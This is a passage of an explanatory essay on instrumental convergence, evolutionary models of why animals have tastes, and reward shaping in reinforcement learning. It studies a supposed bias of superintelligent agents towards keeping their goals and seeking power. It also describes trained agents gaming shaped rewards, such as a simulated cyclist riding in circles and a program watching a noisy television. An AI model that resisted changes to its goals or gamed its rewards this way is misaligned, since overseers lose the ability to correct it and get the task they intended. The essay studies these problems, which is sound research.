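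A goal can be useful without being worth pursuing, because an agent also has to consider what it would give up, which depends on its other goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which would take more of his time than the money is worth to him.

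Gallow therefore asked what we should expect an agent to choose if we knew nothing about its desires. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, who assigns a score to each way the world could turn out, and supposed that these scores are drawn at random. Every outcome has the same expected score, scores are equally likely to fall above or below that average, and each score is independent of the others. Sia knows her own desires and maximises expected utility, and the random draw represents only the uncertainty of the people predicting her.

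If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would make her rich and the other would destroy her.

With three or more acts, a bias appears. Assume that each outcome's score comes from the same bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If act $A$ leads to outcome $W$ with probability $P_A(W)$, then the standard deviation of its expected utility is

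$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}.$$

This is $\sigma$ for an act with one certain outcome, but $\sigma/2$ for an act with four equally likely outcomes, because the good and bad scores partly cancel. If Sia has one certain act and two acts with four equally likely outcomes, the certain act will be her favourite about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. So she is biased towards leaving less to chance. But the certain act is also her least favourite about 40% of the time, so the bias gives Kate no reason to think that predictable careers are safer. Kate doesn't know her own future desires, and if she averages over them, the three acts have equal expected value.

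Gallow's second bias is towards keeping later choices open. Suppose Sia sees one prize a day for ten days and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she will take the first prize one time in ten and wait the other nine. This bias does carry over to Kate, provided she finds out what she wants before she has to choose. Suppose each of two careers is equally likely to be worth 9 or 3 to her, independently of the other. Committing to one now is worth 6 on average. Waiting until she knows is worth ¾(9) + ¼(3) = 7.5 on average, since at least one career will be worth 9 three times in four.

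The third bias is towards keeping the same desires, which is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's analysis supported. Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose *a*. She may care about the change itself, so there are three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each outcome is equally likely to rank highest for her, she has a two-thirds chance of keeping her desires.

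He found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. A bias towards having more choices can even work against survival. In one of his examples, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. More of her possible plans start with roulette, so if she picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably play.

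### What counts as having more options

Gallow's example depends on counting plans, which is no better a measure than counting the jobs a degree leads to. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) instead compares the results an agent could bring about. He treats an option as a *lottery*, a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes, and describes each position by all the lotteries available from it.

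Tarsney proves that when one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose the larger position. The agent might not care about the extra lotteries, but it loses nothing by having them. If the larger position extends the smaller one in every direction, as having more money might if money helped with everything, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some small risk to get it.

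By this measure, survival does look like a good goal, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. Free information does too, because an agent can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Kate's summer in the hospital wasn't free, but the same reasoning suggests she should find out what she can while that takes little time or effort.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney lets two routes lead to the same outcome, while Gallow lets Sia care about the route as well. For Gallow, being alive and doing nothing is therefore a different outcome from being dead, and Sia might prefer being dead. If different routes always lead to different outcomes, no position offers every outcome available from another. Tarsney's description seems better for an agent that mostly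 cares about where it ends up.

Even by Tarsney's account, most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, as Kate's choice between a biology degree and a band tour would. He also considers positions that count as larger only when some outcomes are swapped for others, such as counting three medical careers as more than two musical ones. He shows that being larger in this sense guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose that position as the smaller one. Without knowing something about what Kate wants, one often can't say which choice leaves her with more options.

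Having more options can also be a burden, because, as Gallow notes, it takes longer to choose among them, and it isn't irrational to want fewer. This matters a great deal for bounded agents, since Bratman argued for plans on the grounds that they reduce the options to consider. Kate might reasonably keep her savings and health for unknown future purposes, which takes little thought, but refuse to spend another evening wondering about dentistry.

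### Whether an agent must try to keep its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge the bias towards keeping one's desires at a more basic level, by denying that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument concerns only means-rationality. They argue that dropping a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because the agent never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

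Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up no longer wanting to paint the wall. She worked towards the goal while she had it, and her inaction on the second day wasn't a failure to pursue it, because by then it was no longer her goal.

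A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argued that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it wouldn't be unless she pressed it. The paper anticipates this objection. It accepts that Marian would normally be irrational to throw away something she needed for the job, such as her brushes, but makes an exception for the goal itself, because by the time the wall goes unpainted she no longer has a goal to fail at. The critic answered that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, and that Marian could see on the first day that keeping the goal was one of them.

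The dispute depends on what it means to have a goal. If Marian's goal is that the wall should end up blue, the critic is right, because on the first day she cares about the result on the second, regardless of what she will want by then. If having a goal only commits her to working towards it for as long as she has it, she can drop it without making a mistake. Southan said in the discussion that preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that the paper claims only that abandoning one isn't irrational. That claim is compatible with Gallow's calculation, in which Sia scores future outcomes by her present desires, but it challenges the assumption that she has to score them that way.

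The argument also assumes that if Marian was irrational, there must have been a moment at which she was. Sergio Tenenbaum rejects this. In his view, which Andreou (2023) discusses, someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Kate could have had a good excuse for not studying every evening of the year and still have been foolish to fail the exam. Other philosophers doubt that any requirements of rationality apply across time. Doody (2019) suggests that wavering merely seems irrational, and that it seems so because people want to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about their lives, which wavering spoils. If so, Kate has a reason to finish what she starts, but only because she wants that kind of story.

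Sia and Marian are deciding whether to keep something they want for its own sake. Kate's daily timetable, her choice of hospital and perhaps even surgery, by contrast, are proximate goals, and she can drop any of them without giving up what she wanted them for. Gallow's odds also don't count against changing one's deeper desires on purpose. In his example, Sia prefers to change hers one time in three, and Callard's concertgoer, who pinches herself to stay awake, would rather have different tastes.

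## Evolutionary models of why animals want more than offspring

Even Callard's concertgoer has to start from tastes she never chose. Natural selection gave people many of these, including the pleasures of food and sex. Because selection favors traits only insofar as they increase the number of surviving offspring, economists have asked why animals want anything besides offspring.

An animal that wanted only offspring and understood the world perfectly would eat only when eating raised the number of offspring it could expect. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that such an animal would leave more descendants than one that also cared about eating for its own sake, so a taste for food seems to be a handicap.

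An animal could also follow a fixed instinct for every choice instead of having wants. With 100 foods, it would need 4,950 instincts, one for each possible pair. An animal that gives each food a score needs only 100 scores and the ability to compare two of them. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) uses this argument to explain why animals would have a utility function at all. The argument doesn't explain why the function includes food as well as offspring.

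Economists often describe selection as an employer who sets an employee's incentives and then leaves the employee to deal with local conditions. This is shorthand for a process in which animals inherit slightly different tastes, and the tastes that lead to more offspring become more common.

### Learning from meals instead of births

An animal that cared only about offspring would have to learn from its own births which choices led to more of them, and births are rare. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring two times in three and one otherwise. Option B produces two offspring one time in three and one otherwise. An animal tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and chooses at random if they tie. It commits to B, the worse option, one time in three.

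After the trial, these experimenters average about 1.56 offspring, while animals born preferring A average 1.67. Over ten generations, this small difference would roughly halve the number of the experimenters' descendants relative to those of the other animals.

Food gives an animal much more evidence than births do. Suppose an animal can look for food at A or B, and finds a meal on two days in three at A and on one day in three at B (these numbers are invented). After one day at each place, it picks the wrong one a third of the time. After ten days at each, it picks the wrong one about 6% of the time, and after thirty days, 0.4%. The trial takes two months, whereas thirty births under each option could take longer than the animal's life. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* makes the related point that an animal's reproductive success plays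 out over longer than its lifespan, so it must learn from signals that come sooner.

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) models this. An animal chooses repeatedly between two options whose yields it doesn't know. Each yield is a rate of consumption, and the animal inherits a utility function that scores each rate of consumption by the average rate of offspring it brings. The animal alternates between the options, keeps a running total of the difference in their scores, and commits to the one with the higher total once the difference is large enough. It needs no beliefs about probabilities, but with enough repetitions it does as well as possible.

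The scores have to depend on how many offspring the food produces, not simply on the amount of food. If twice as much food brings less than twice as many offspring, a steady supply can be better than a larger but erratic one, so an animal that scored options by calories could choose wrongly. Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that does as well as possible, whatever the two options yield, must behave as if it used this utility function.

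Robson compares such an animal to a chess program, which can't search to the end of the game. The program looks a few moves ahead and adds up scores for the pieces and the position. Its programmers could base those scores on many completed games. A player who has lost a queen can learn from the mistake long before losing the game.

Some evidence suggests that animals can learn this way. Robson cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two sources of reward with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some reward early on to find out which source was better, and they came within 5% of the best possible total. The experiment shows that birds can explore sensibly when they already want the reward, but it doesn't explain why they came to want it.

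The philosopher Jack Vromen makes a similar objection in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. He points out that Robson's animal already has a utility function and enough memory to keep the running total. An animal with a worse memory might stay with an option if the last result satisfied it and otherwise switch. This is satisficing without recall, but the animal could go on switching forever. Vromen concludes that Robson has really explained why an animal that already has tastes would benefit from becoming cleverer. He adds that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced such problems. These are fair criticisms of the model as history. But the argument about rare births doesn't depend on that history, because an animal can't learn much from a handful of births, whatever rule it uses.

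### A liking that corrects mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels study how an animal decides whether a meal is worth the risk of getting it, a decision Robson's animal doesn't face. An animal survives to reproduce with probability $p$ if it accepts the meal and $q$ if it rejects it, so the true gain from accepting is $\Delta=p-q$. The animal can't observe this gain directly, so it estimates $p$ and $q$ from what it sees. Its estimated gain, $\delta$, is the difference between the two estimates.

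Suppose the animal values success at 1 and failure at 0, and gets an extra utility $y$ from the meal itself, whatever happens afterwards. It then accepts when

$$y+\delta>0.$$

If $y$ is 0.2, for example, the animal will eat even when it thinks eating lowers its chance of success, as long as it thinks the loss is less than 20 percentage points.

To find the best $y$, imagine making the liking slightly stronger. This changes the animal's choice only when it was almost indifferent, which happens when $\delta$ is close to $-y$. In those cases it now eats where it would have refused. If eating helps on average in those cases, animals with the stronger liking leave more offspring. If eating does harm on average, animals with a weaker liking do better. Selection stops favouring a change in either direction when the true gain averages zero at the point of indifference:

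$$E[\Delta\mid\delta=-y]=0.$$

The left-hand side is the average true gain when the animal estimates a gain of $-y$. The argument assumes that the average true gain never falls as the estimate rises.

If the animal processes its information flawlessly, the true gain averages 10 points when it estimates 10, and zero when it estimates zero, so the best $y$ is zero. An animal that makes mistakes will almost always need some liking or dislike. The exception is when its mistakes happen to average out exactly where it estimates a gain of zero.

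In one of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples, $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. The chance of success without the meal is always ⅓, but the animal doesn't know this and relies on a useless signal that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When it estimates a gain of $d$, the true gain averages $\tfrac16+\tfrac{d}{2}$. This is zero when $d$ is −⅓, so the best liking is ⅓.

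With no liking for the meal, this animal succeeds 50% of the time. With a liking of ⅓ it succeeds 52.5% of the time, and with perfect information it would succeed 55.6% of the time. With a liking of 1 it would eat everything and again succeed 50% of the time. The best liking is $1-2q$, and the true value of $q$ here is ⅓. If $q$ were ½, the best liking would be zero, although the animal would still make mistakes. If $q$ were above ½, the best liking would be negative.

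The liking corrects the animal's mistake in close cases, the only ones where it can change the decision, rather than its average mistake. Suppose the true gain from eating averages 0.1 plus half of the animal's estimate, and the animal usually estimates a gain of 0.6. The true gain is then usually about 0.4, so the animal tends to overrate eating. But when it estimates a loss of 0.2, the true gain averages zero, so it does best with a liking of 0.2. In close cases like this one, the animal underrates eating.

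The liking should also be stronger when the animal's estimates are less informative. If the true gain rose by only a tenth as much as the estimate, the best liking would be 1, the same as for success itself. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't hold off blinking for more than a few seconds, since they rarely have good information that they should.

Selection could instead improve the animal's beliefs, but that would require much more complicated inherited changes. A mutation can easily make an animal like carrots a little more, and if this helps, the taste will spread. It's much harder for mutations to build a brain that knows about vitamin A and its effects on health. Samuelson and Swinkels note that a fairly complete account of basic grammar could fit in a couple of dozen pages, while even our present knowledge of nutrition would fill thousands.

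On this theory, how much an animal likes an act depends both on how good the act is for it and on how wrong the animal is about that. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex doesn't need to enjoy courtship. In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) accept this but reject the conclusion, which they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that likings are therefore unrelated to what is good for an animal. If animals underestimate how good the good acts are and how bad the bad ones are, correcting for these mistakes will make them like the good acts and dislike the bad ones. Korb and Brumley's simulations produced positive, negative and negligible correlations between liking and benefit, depending on the mistakes. They are right that the theory doesn't generally separate the two, though Samuelson and Swinkels had themselves said that animals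 will tend to like more valuable acts more.

Korb and Brumley also suspect that feelings evolved before foresight. Animals that acted on their feelings alone would have died out unless they liked roughly the right things, and their descendants would have kept those likings after evolving foresight. Korb and Brumley admit that this history is speculative.

### How temptation can follow

The same liking may have to guide choices in different situations. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a hunter who likes steak. He may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt, so he should usually trust his judgement about whether to go. He knows much less about whether he can safely leave a steak uneaten, because even after many good years there could be a famine next year. A liking strong enough to make him eat the steaks he ought to eat would also send him on hunts that he rightly thinks too dangerous.

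The hunter does better if he has a moderate liking for steak and also feels worse when he leaves a visible steak uneaten. In one numerical example, the best incentive to eat is ⅛ when he has to hunt and ⅜ when the steak is in front of him. He can get both from a liking of ⅛ and a penalty of ¼ for refusing a steak he can see.

Suppose he estimates a 40% chance of success if he eats the steak. The table shows how his utility depends on what he thinks his chance would be if he didn't eat it.

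| Estimated chance without the steak | Eats the steak | Leaves a visible steak | No steak in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.525 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

He eats the steak in the first row and resists it in the second, but in both he would have been happier if he had never seen it. This could explain why a dieter avoids a steakhouse even when she's certain she would order a salad. Impatience alone doesn't explain her choice as well, because she never gives in and the steak makes her feel worse immediately.

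The same theory can produce the opposite of temptation. When Samuelson and Swinkels make the steak less valuable on average, the hunter does best with a dislike of eating it and a bonus for refusing one he can see. They expect temptation to be more common because people usually know more about how to get something than about the long-term effects of having it. This is plausible, but they don't prove it mathematically.

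### Tastes that carry inherited information

In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, an animal needs a liking for things other than offspring because it misinterprets what it sees. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) shows that even an animal that reasoned perfectly could need such a liking, because its ancestors' survival can reflect information the animal doesn't have.

Suppose an animal chooses an amount of fat to eat, $x$, measured relative to some ordinary amount. The state $\sigma$ is the best amount, measured the same way. Two signals carry information about $\sigma$. The animal sees its own signal $t$, such as how much other food is around. Nature's signal $s$ represents facts that have stayed the same long enough for selection to respond to them, such as fat being a good source of energy. The animal never sees $s$, but its inherited tastes can depend on it.

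Rayo and Robson's theorem gives a utility function that makes the animal choose as well as if it knew both signals. Write $F(x,\sigma)$ for fitness, the number of offspring adjusted for their quality. When there is one quantity to choose, the utility function is

$$U=F(x,\sigma)+\alpha(x,s),$$

$$\alpha(x,s)=-\int_0^x E\big[F_x(z,\sigma)\mid t(z,s)\big]\,dz.$$

Here $F_x$ is the rate at which fitness changes as the animal eats more, and $t(z,s)$ is the value of the animal's own signal that would make $z$ the ideal amount. At the ideal amount, an animal that knew only $t$ would often think it should eat a little more or a little less. The added term cancels this error. The theorem requires that the benefit of each extra unit shrinks as $x$ rises, that extra units are more valuable in higher states, and that higher signals indicate higher states.

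Suppose $\sigma$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and each signal equals $\sigma$ plus independent bell-curve noise of variance 1. Let fitness be $-(x-\sigma)^2/2$, so the animal loses more the further it is from the best amount. For such signals, the best estimate of $\sigma$ is

$$E[\sigma\mid t]=\frac t2,\qquad E[\sigma\mid s,t]=\frac{s+t}{3}.$$

An animal that cares only about fitness and sees only $t$ will choose $t/2$. The ideal choice is $(s+t)/3$. For a given amount $x$ to be ideal, the animal's signal would have to be $t(x,s)=3x-s$. Fitness changes at the rate $\sigma-x$, and an animal with that signal would expect this rate to be

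$$\frac{3x-s}{2}-x=\frac{x-s}{2}.$$

Adding up the negative of this from 0 to $x$ gives

$$\alpha(x,s)=\frac{sx}{2}-\frac{x^2}{4}.$$

The animal now eats until one more unit adds nothing to its expected utility:

$$\frac t2-x+\frac s2-\frac x2=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{s+t}{3}.$$

If $s$ is 2 and $t$ is 1, for example, the animal chooses 1 instead of ½. It finds fat more appealing than it otherwise would, without knowing that $s$ is 2.

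Both parts of the taste matter. The first, $sx/2$, makes the animal want more fat when $s$ is high, but on its own it would lead the animal to choose $(s+t)/2$, which is too extreme. The second, $-x^2/4$, makes the animal respond less to both signals. Together they make the animal dislike straying from $s$, since $sx/2-x^2/4$ equals $-(x-s)^2/4$ plus a constant. The taste reduces the average loss of fitness from ¼ to ⅙.

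The animal in this example still cares about fitness as well as fat. But because its fitness depends entirely on $x$ and $\sigma$, one can rewrite its utility function in terms of those two quantities, without mentioning offspring. One could then describe the animal as wanting an amount of food that suits its needs, with a bias towards fat.

### Which fears to build in

In Rayo and Robson's examples, tastes have more influence when the inherited information is more precise than the animal's own. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, where hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers. They say rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers meet many more of them. But people seldom have a good reason to approach a polar bear and often have one to cross a river, so it makes sense for instinctive fear to keep hikers away from bears and for hikers to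 judge for themselves whether to cross a river.

Samuelson and Swinkels point out that it also matters whether an animal can survive finding out that it is wrong. Suppose a swamp contains poisonous snakes, and each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite but otherwise gives no sign of danger. Someone who crosses 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying. Now suppose a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest sick. Eating one mushroom is twice as dangerous as crossing the swamp once, but someone who eats one will probably get sick, survive and stop. People can therefore risk trying unfamiliar mushrooms, but they need a fear of snakes that doesn't fade when someone tells them the swamp is safe.

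These examples fit the theory well, but they don't test it much, since the economists already knew which things people fear. A better test would measure how informative people's experience has been about many dangers and then predict how stubborn each fear is.

### When an agent understands its own tastes

A clever agent could work out the hidden information from its own tastes. If it noticed how strongly it was drawn to fat, it could calculate $s$. In the example above, it would then estimate $\sigma$ as $(s+t)/3$. But because it would still have the taste, it would count $s$ twice and choose $(5s+2t)/9$.

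| Agent | Choice | Choice when $s=2$ and $t=1$ | Average loss of fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taste for fat | $t/2$ | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Taste for fat, doesn't infer $s$ | $(s+t)/3$ | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Taste for fat, infers $s$ | $(5s+2t)/9$ | 1.33 | 0.204 |

The clever agent does worse than the one that simply follows its appetite, but better than an agent with no taste for fat. It could do as well as possible by ignoring its taste for fat once it had learned $s$, but it has no reason to, because it likes fat.

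If animals had always made this inference, selection would have favoured much weaker tastes, because a very slight preference would be enough to reveal $s$ and would hardly distort the choice. Human appetites are stronger than that, which suggests that our ancestors rarely reasoned in this way. Samuelson and Swinkels also think it unlikely that our ancestors systematically treated their emotions as evidence.

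People can now treat their feelings as evidence, and Samuelson and Swinkels recommend it. For example, a pregnant woman who craves a food has some reason to think it would be good for the baby, even if she doesn't know why. Someone who feels uneasy about a business deal may also be responding to something real. But anyone who reasons like this should remember that the feeling is already influencing the decision.

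Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, describe another design that works only if the agent doesn't understand it. They start from the finding that people expect to be happier in California, although Californians are no happier than anyone else. In their model, utility has upper and lower limits, and people make mistakes when two options feel almost equally good. It therefore helps if their feelings readjust after each success or failure, so that they are most sensitive to the differences likely to matter next. But people who foresaw this adjustment would have less reason to pursue success, so in the model they overestimate how much a choice will affect their happiness.

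### When the environment changes

Inherited information can also go out of date. Suppose conditions change so that $s$ is no longer related to how much fat is best, but animals keep their old tastes. Their average loss of fitness rises from 0.167 to 0.389, which is worse than the 0.250 they would lose with no taste for fat. Selection would eventually weaken the taste, but that could take many generations.

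Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of putting on 20 pounds of fat before winter. This made sense when famine was likely, but makes less sense for someone with a supermarket nearby. That person can ignore the urge to eat more because they know how conditions have changed. It's harder to decide whether to follow an unexplained craving, since the person can't tell which ancestral conditions made it useful or whether those conditions still hold.

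Contraception separates sex from offspring much more directly. Rayo and Robson mention it as one reason why the tastes in their model may no longer serve reproduction. They also note that birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen, which they take as evidence that people will give up expected offspring for other things. They offer no data on this, and the fall in births alone doesn't establish it, because parents with fewer children may invest more in each one, and Rayo and Robson's measure of offspring allows for quality as well as number.

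Even if contraception reduces people's fitness, using it isn't necessarily a mistake for them. In evolutionary terms, sex was a proximate goal that led to offspring, but a couple may want it for its own sake, and their ultimate goal might be a good life with two children or none. If they learn that they have this desire because of how it affected their ancestors' reproduction, they still have to decide how much that matters to them.

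## The mathematics of added rewards and simplified measures

Engineers who train programs have the same problem that Robson's animals had with births. The result that matters happens too rarely to learn from, so they add a reward for something that happens sooner, a method called *reward shaping*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

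### When an added reward is harmless

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows numerically how added rewards can go wrong, and the same numbers work for a loop of three places. Suppose a cyclist can ride from A to B to C, and from C can either return to A or go on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 100 points and ends the ride, while every other move loses 1 point. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for each move from A to B or from B to C. A full lap now earns 6 points and loses 3, so each extra lap before finishing raises the total by 3 points.

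The designer can fix this by giving each place a number, called its *potential*, and adding the change in potential to the cyclist's reward on each move. Let A have a potential of 0, B of 3 and C of 6.

| Move | Cost | Bonus for progress only | Bonus from potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| C to A | −1 | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap, with costs | −3 | +3 | −3 |

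The bonuses from potentials cancel when an agent returns to the state where it started, for the same reason that a hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended.

Most learning programs also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The bonus has to allow for this. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a lap that pays 3, 3 and −6 is worth $3+0.9(3)-0.81(6)=0.84$ points, so circling would again earn a little. The correct bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

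$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the potential. This pays 2.7, 2.4 and −6 on the three moves, which comes to zero after discounting. Over any path of $N$ moves, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

With discounting, the first term on the right approaches zero as the path gets longer. If the task has an end, the designer can remove this term by setting the potential there to zero. The other term depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

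Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this theorem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task. For example, a bonus of 0.01 points per lap doesn't cancel. It does no harm in the table above because each lap loses the agent 3 points, but it would do harm if laps lost none. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a particular task can have harmless bonuses that no potential produces.

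People can make the cyclist's mistake too. Someone on a diet who pays herself $10 for each pound she loses, and gives nothing back when she regains it, can earn $10 every month by losing and regaining the same pound.

A bonus can be harmless without being useful. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because the agent could then find its best action by looking one move ahead. But a designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, so Ng and colleagues suggest rough estimates based on the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals completed. Bonuses of this kind may not help much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared them with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and found that they barely sped up learning, though their size needed less careful tuning.

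The theorem also explains why a potential-based reward could not replace the liking for food in Samuelson and Swinkels' model. That liking helps an animal by changing its choices when it misjudges a meal. A potential-based reward never changes the choices of an agent that plans as well as its beliefs allow, even if those beliefs are wrong, because the added terms cancel whatever happens. It can help only an agent that is still learning or can't plan far enough ahead. Simulations have found that limited agents sometimes gain from internal rewards that do change the best policy.

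### Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent that doesn't know where the rewards are has to explore. Engineers often encourage this with a *curiosity bonus*, an added reward for encountering something new. A common version rewards the agent for making poor predictions about what will happen next. The bonus is small in places where the agent already predicts well, so it should move on to less familiar ones.

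Novelty bonuses usually fall outside Ng and colleagues' theorem because they depend on what the program has already seen. The program gets a large bonus for its first visit to a corridor and a small one for its tenth, so no fixed potential for the corridor can produce both. Also, no later penalty cancels the bonus when the program returns to where it started.

Suppose the program finds a television that switches to a random channel whenever the program presses a button. It can never learn to predict the next picture, so it can keep collecting the bonus forever. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) recreated this problem in a row of eight rooms. The program starts in the first room, the only real reward is in the last, and each episode lasts eight moves. In the second and third rooms it can also "watch television", which puts it in one of those two rooms at random. Its predictions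 there are wrong half the time, however long it watches. When each wrong prediction earned 2 points or more, so that watching gave at least 1 point per move on average, the program reliably learned to watch television and collected almost no real reward.

Rewarding a program for accurate predictions instead can leave it sitting in front of a blank wall. Rewarding it for visiting places it has rarely visited would stop it from watching this television indefinitely, since both rooms soon become familiar, but would not stop it from watching one that always shows new pictures.

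### Counting knowledge as part of the situation

Lidayan and colleagues start by redefining the state to include everything the agent has observed so far. The corridor on the first visit and the corridor on the tenth are then different states, and finding something out is a move from one state to another. (The B and A in BAMDP stand for Bayes-adaptive, the usual name for a decision problem set up this way.)

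They illustrate this with a caterpillar that has hatched on a weed worth 21 points a meal. It can crawl to a nearby bush at a cost of 5 points. The bush has a one in ten chance of being worth 150 points a meal and is otherwise bare, and the caterpillar has to try eating there to find out. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, a meal of 21 points at every step forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420 points, and a meal of 150 points is worth 3,000. Trying the bush, and crawling back if it is bare, is worth

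$$-5+0.95\big[0.1(3000)+0.9(-0.95\cdot5+0.95^2\cdot420)\big]\approx600.$$

So the caterpillar should go to the bush. But if it compared only fixed plans, it would stay, because moving to the bush for good, whatever it found there, is worth only 280 points. Lidayan and colleagues point out that many common learning algorithms choose in roughly this way, as though they will never learn anything more. A curiosity bonus can make up for the value of future learning that these algorithms leave out.

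This is like the diner's choice between cafés, but with a discount instead of a fixed number of lunches. If $\gamma$ were 0.8, the caterpillar would gain less from what it learned, and staying would be slightly better, with 105 points compared to about 100.

Lidayan and colleagues then split the value of a state into two parts. If $s$ is the agent's physical situation, $h$ is everything it has observed and $h_0$ is what it knew at the start, then

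$$V(s,h)=\underbrace{V(s,h)-V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of information}}+\underbrace{V(s,h_0)}_{\text{value of opportunity}}.$$

The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing yet. By this definition, bad news has a negative value. A caterpillar that has returned from a bare bush can expect 420 points, while one that has never left the weed can expect 600, so the first caterpillar's information is worth 420 − 600 = −180 points. A caterpillar that has not yet set out, though, would gain about 62 points on average from being told what is on the bush.

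The split between the value of information and the value of opportunity helps explain when a bonus will mislead. A curiosity bonus is supposed to track the value of information, but it can also reward an agent for watching a television that is endlessly unpredictable and shows nothing useful. Other bonuses are supposed to track the value of opportunity. For example, a penalty for surprises may keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers, but it could also make the taxi avoid Times Square because it can't predict the adverts.

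### Which curiosity bonuses are safe

When the state includes the agent's knowledge, a potential can depend on that knowledge. Lidayan and colleagues prove that adding a bonus of $\gamma\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$, where the potential $\phi$ scores the whole history, never changes which way of learning is best over the agent's lifetime. The terms cancel as they did for the cyclist, and no other form of bonus guarantees this result for every task.

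They tested the rule by training small programs to play two slot machines for ten turns. One machine paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the programs had to find out which was which. Training tended to produce programs that explored too much, so they scored each history by how often the program had played the first machine to pay out. When they used this score as a potential, training produced good players sooner and still ended with the best strategy. Giving the score directly as an added reward produced programs that stuck with whichever machine had paid out first, even if it was the bad one.

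Engineers often care less about how a program learns than about how it behaves once trained. A potential based on history can still make that behavior worse. For example, if the potential is the program's latest prediction error, the program can gain reward by finishing every episode in front of the television, where the potential is high. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the bonus eventually does no significant harm if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and then no policy can gain much from it. The theorem doesn't establish how long this will take.

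For example, imagine 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward. If the potential is the number of different levers the program has tried, it can't go above 100. In the experiment, this bonus made the program try more levers than it otherwise would have, and it still settled on the right one. The program can keep earning a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls indefinitely, and with that bonus it kept switching between the right lever and the others.

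The difference also showed up in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to reach a flag on one of the slopes. Lidayan and colleagues first rewarded the car for its current distance from the bottom. It learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would end the episode and the rewards. They then used the same distance as an ordinary potential, which was safe but didn't help, possibly because the car lost its bonus whenever it rolled back to gather speed. A potential based on the greatest distance so far let the car roll back without losing its bonus, and it learned to reach the flag sooner.

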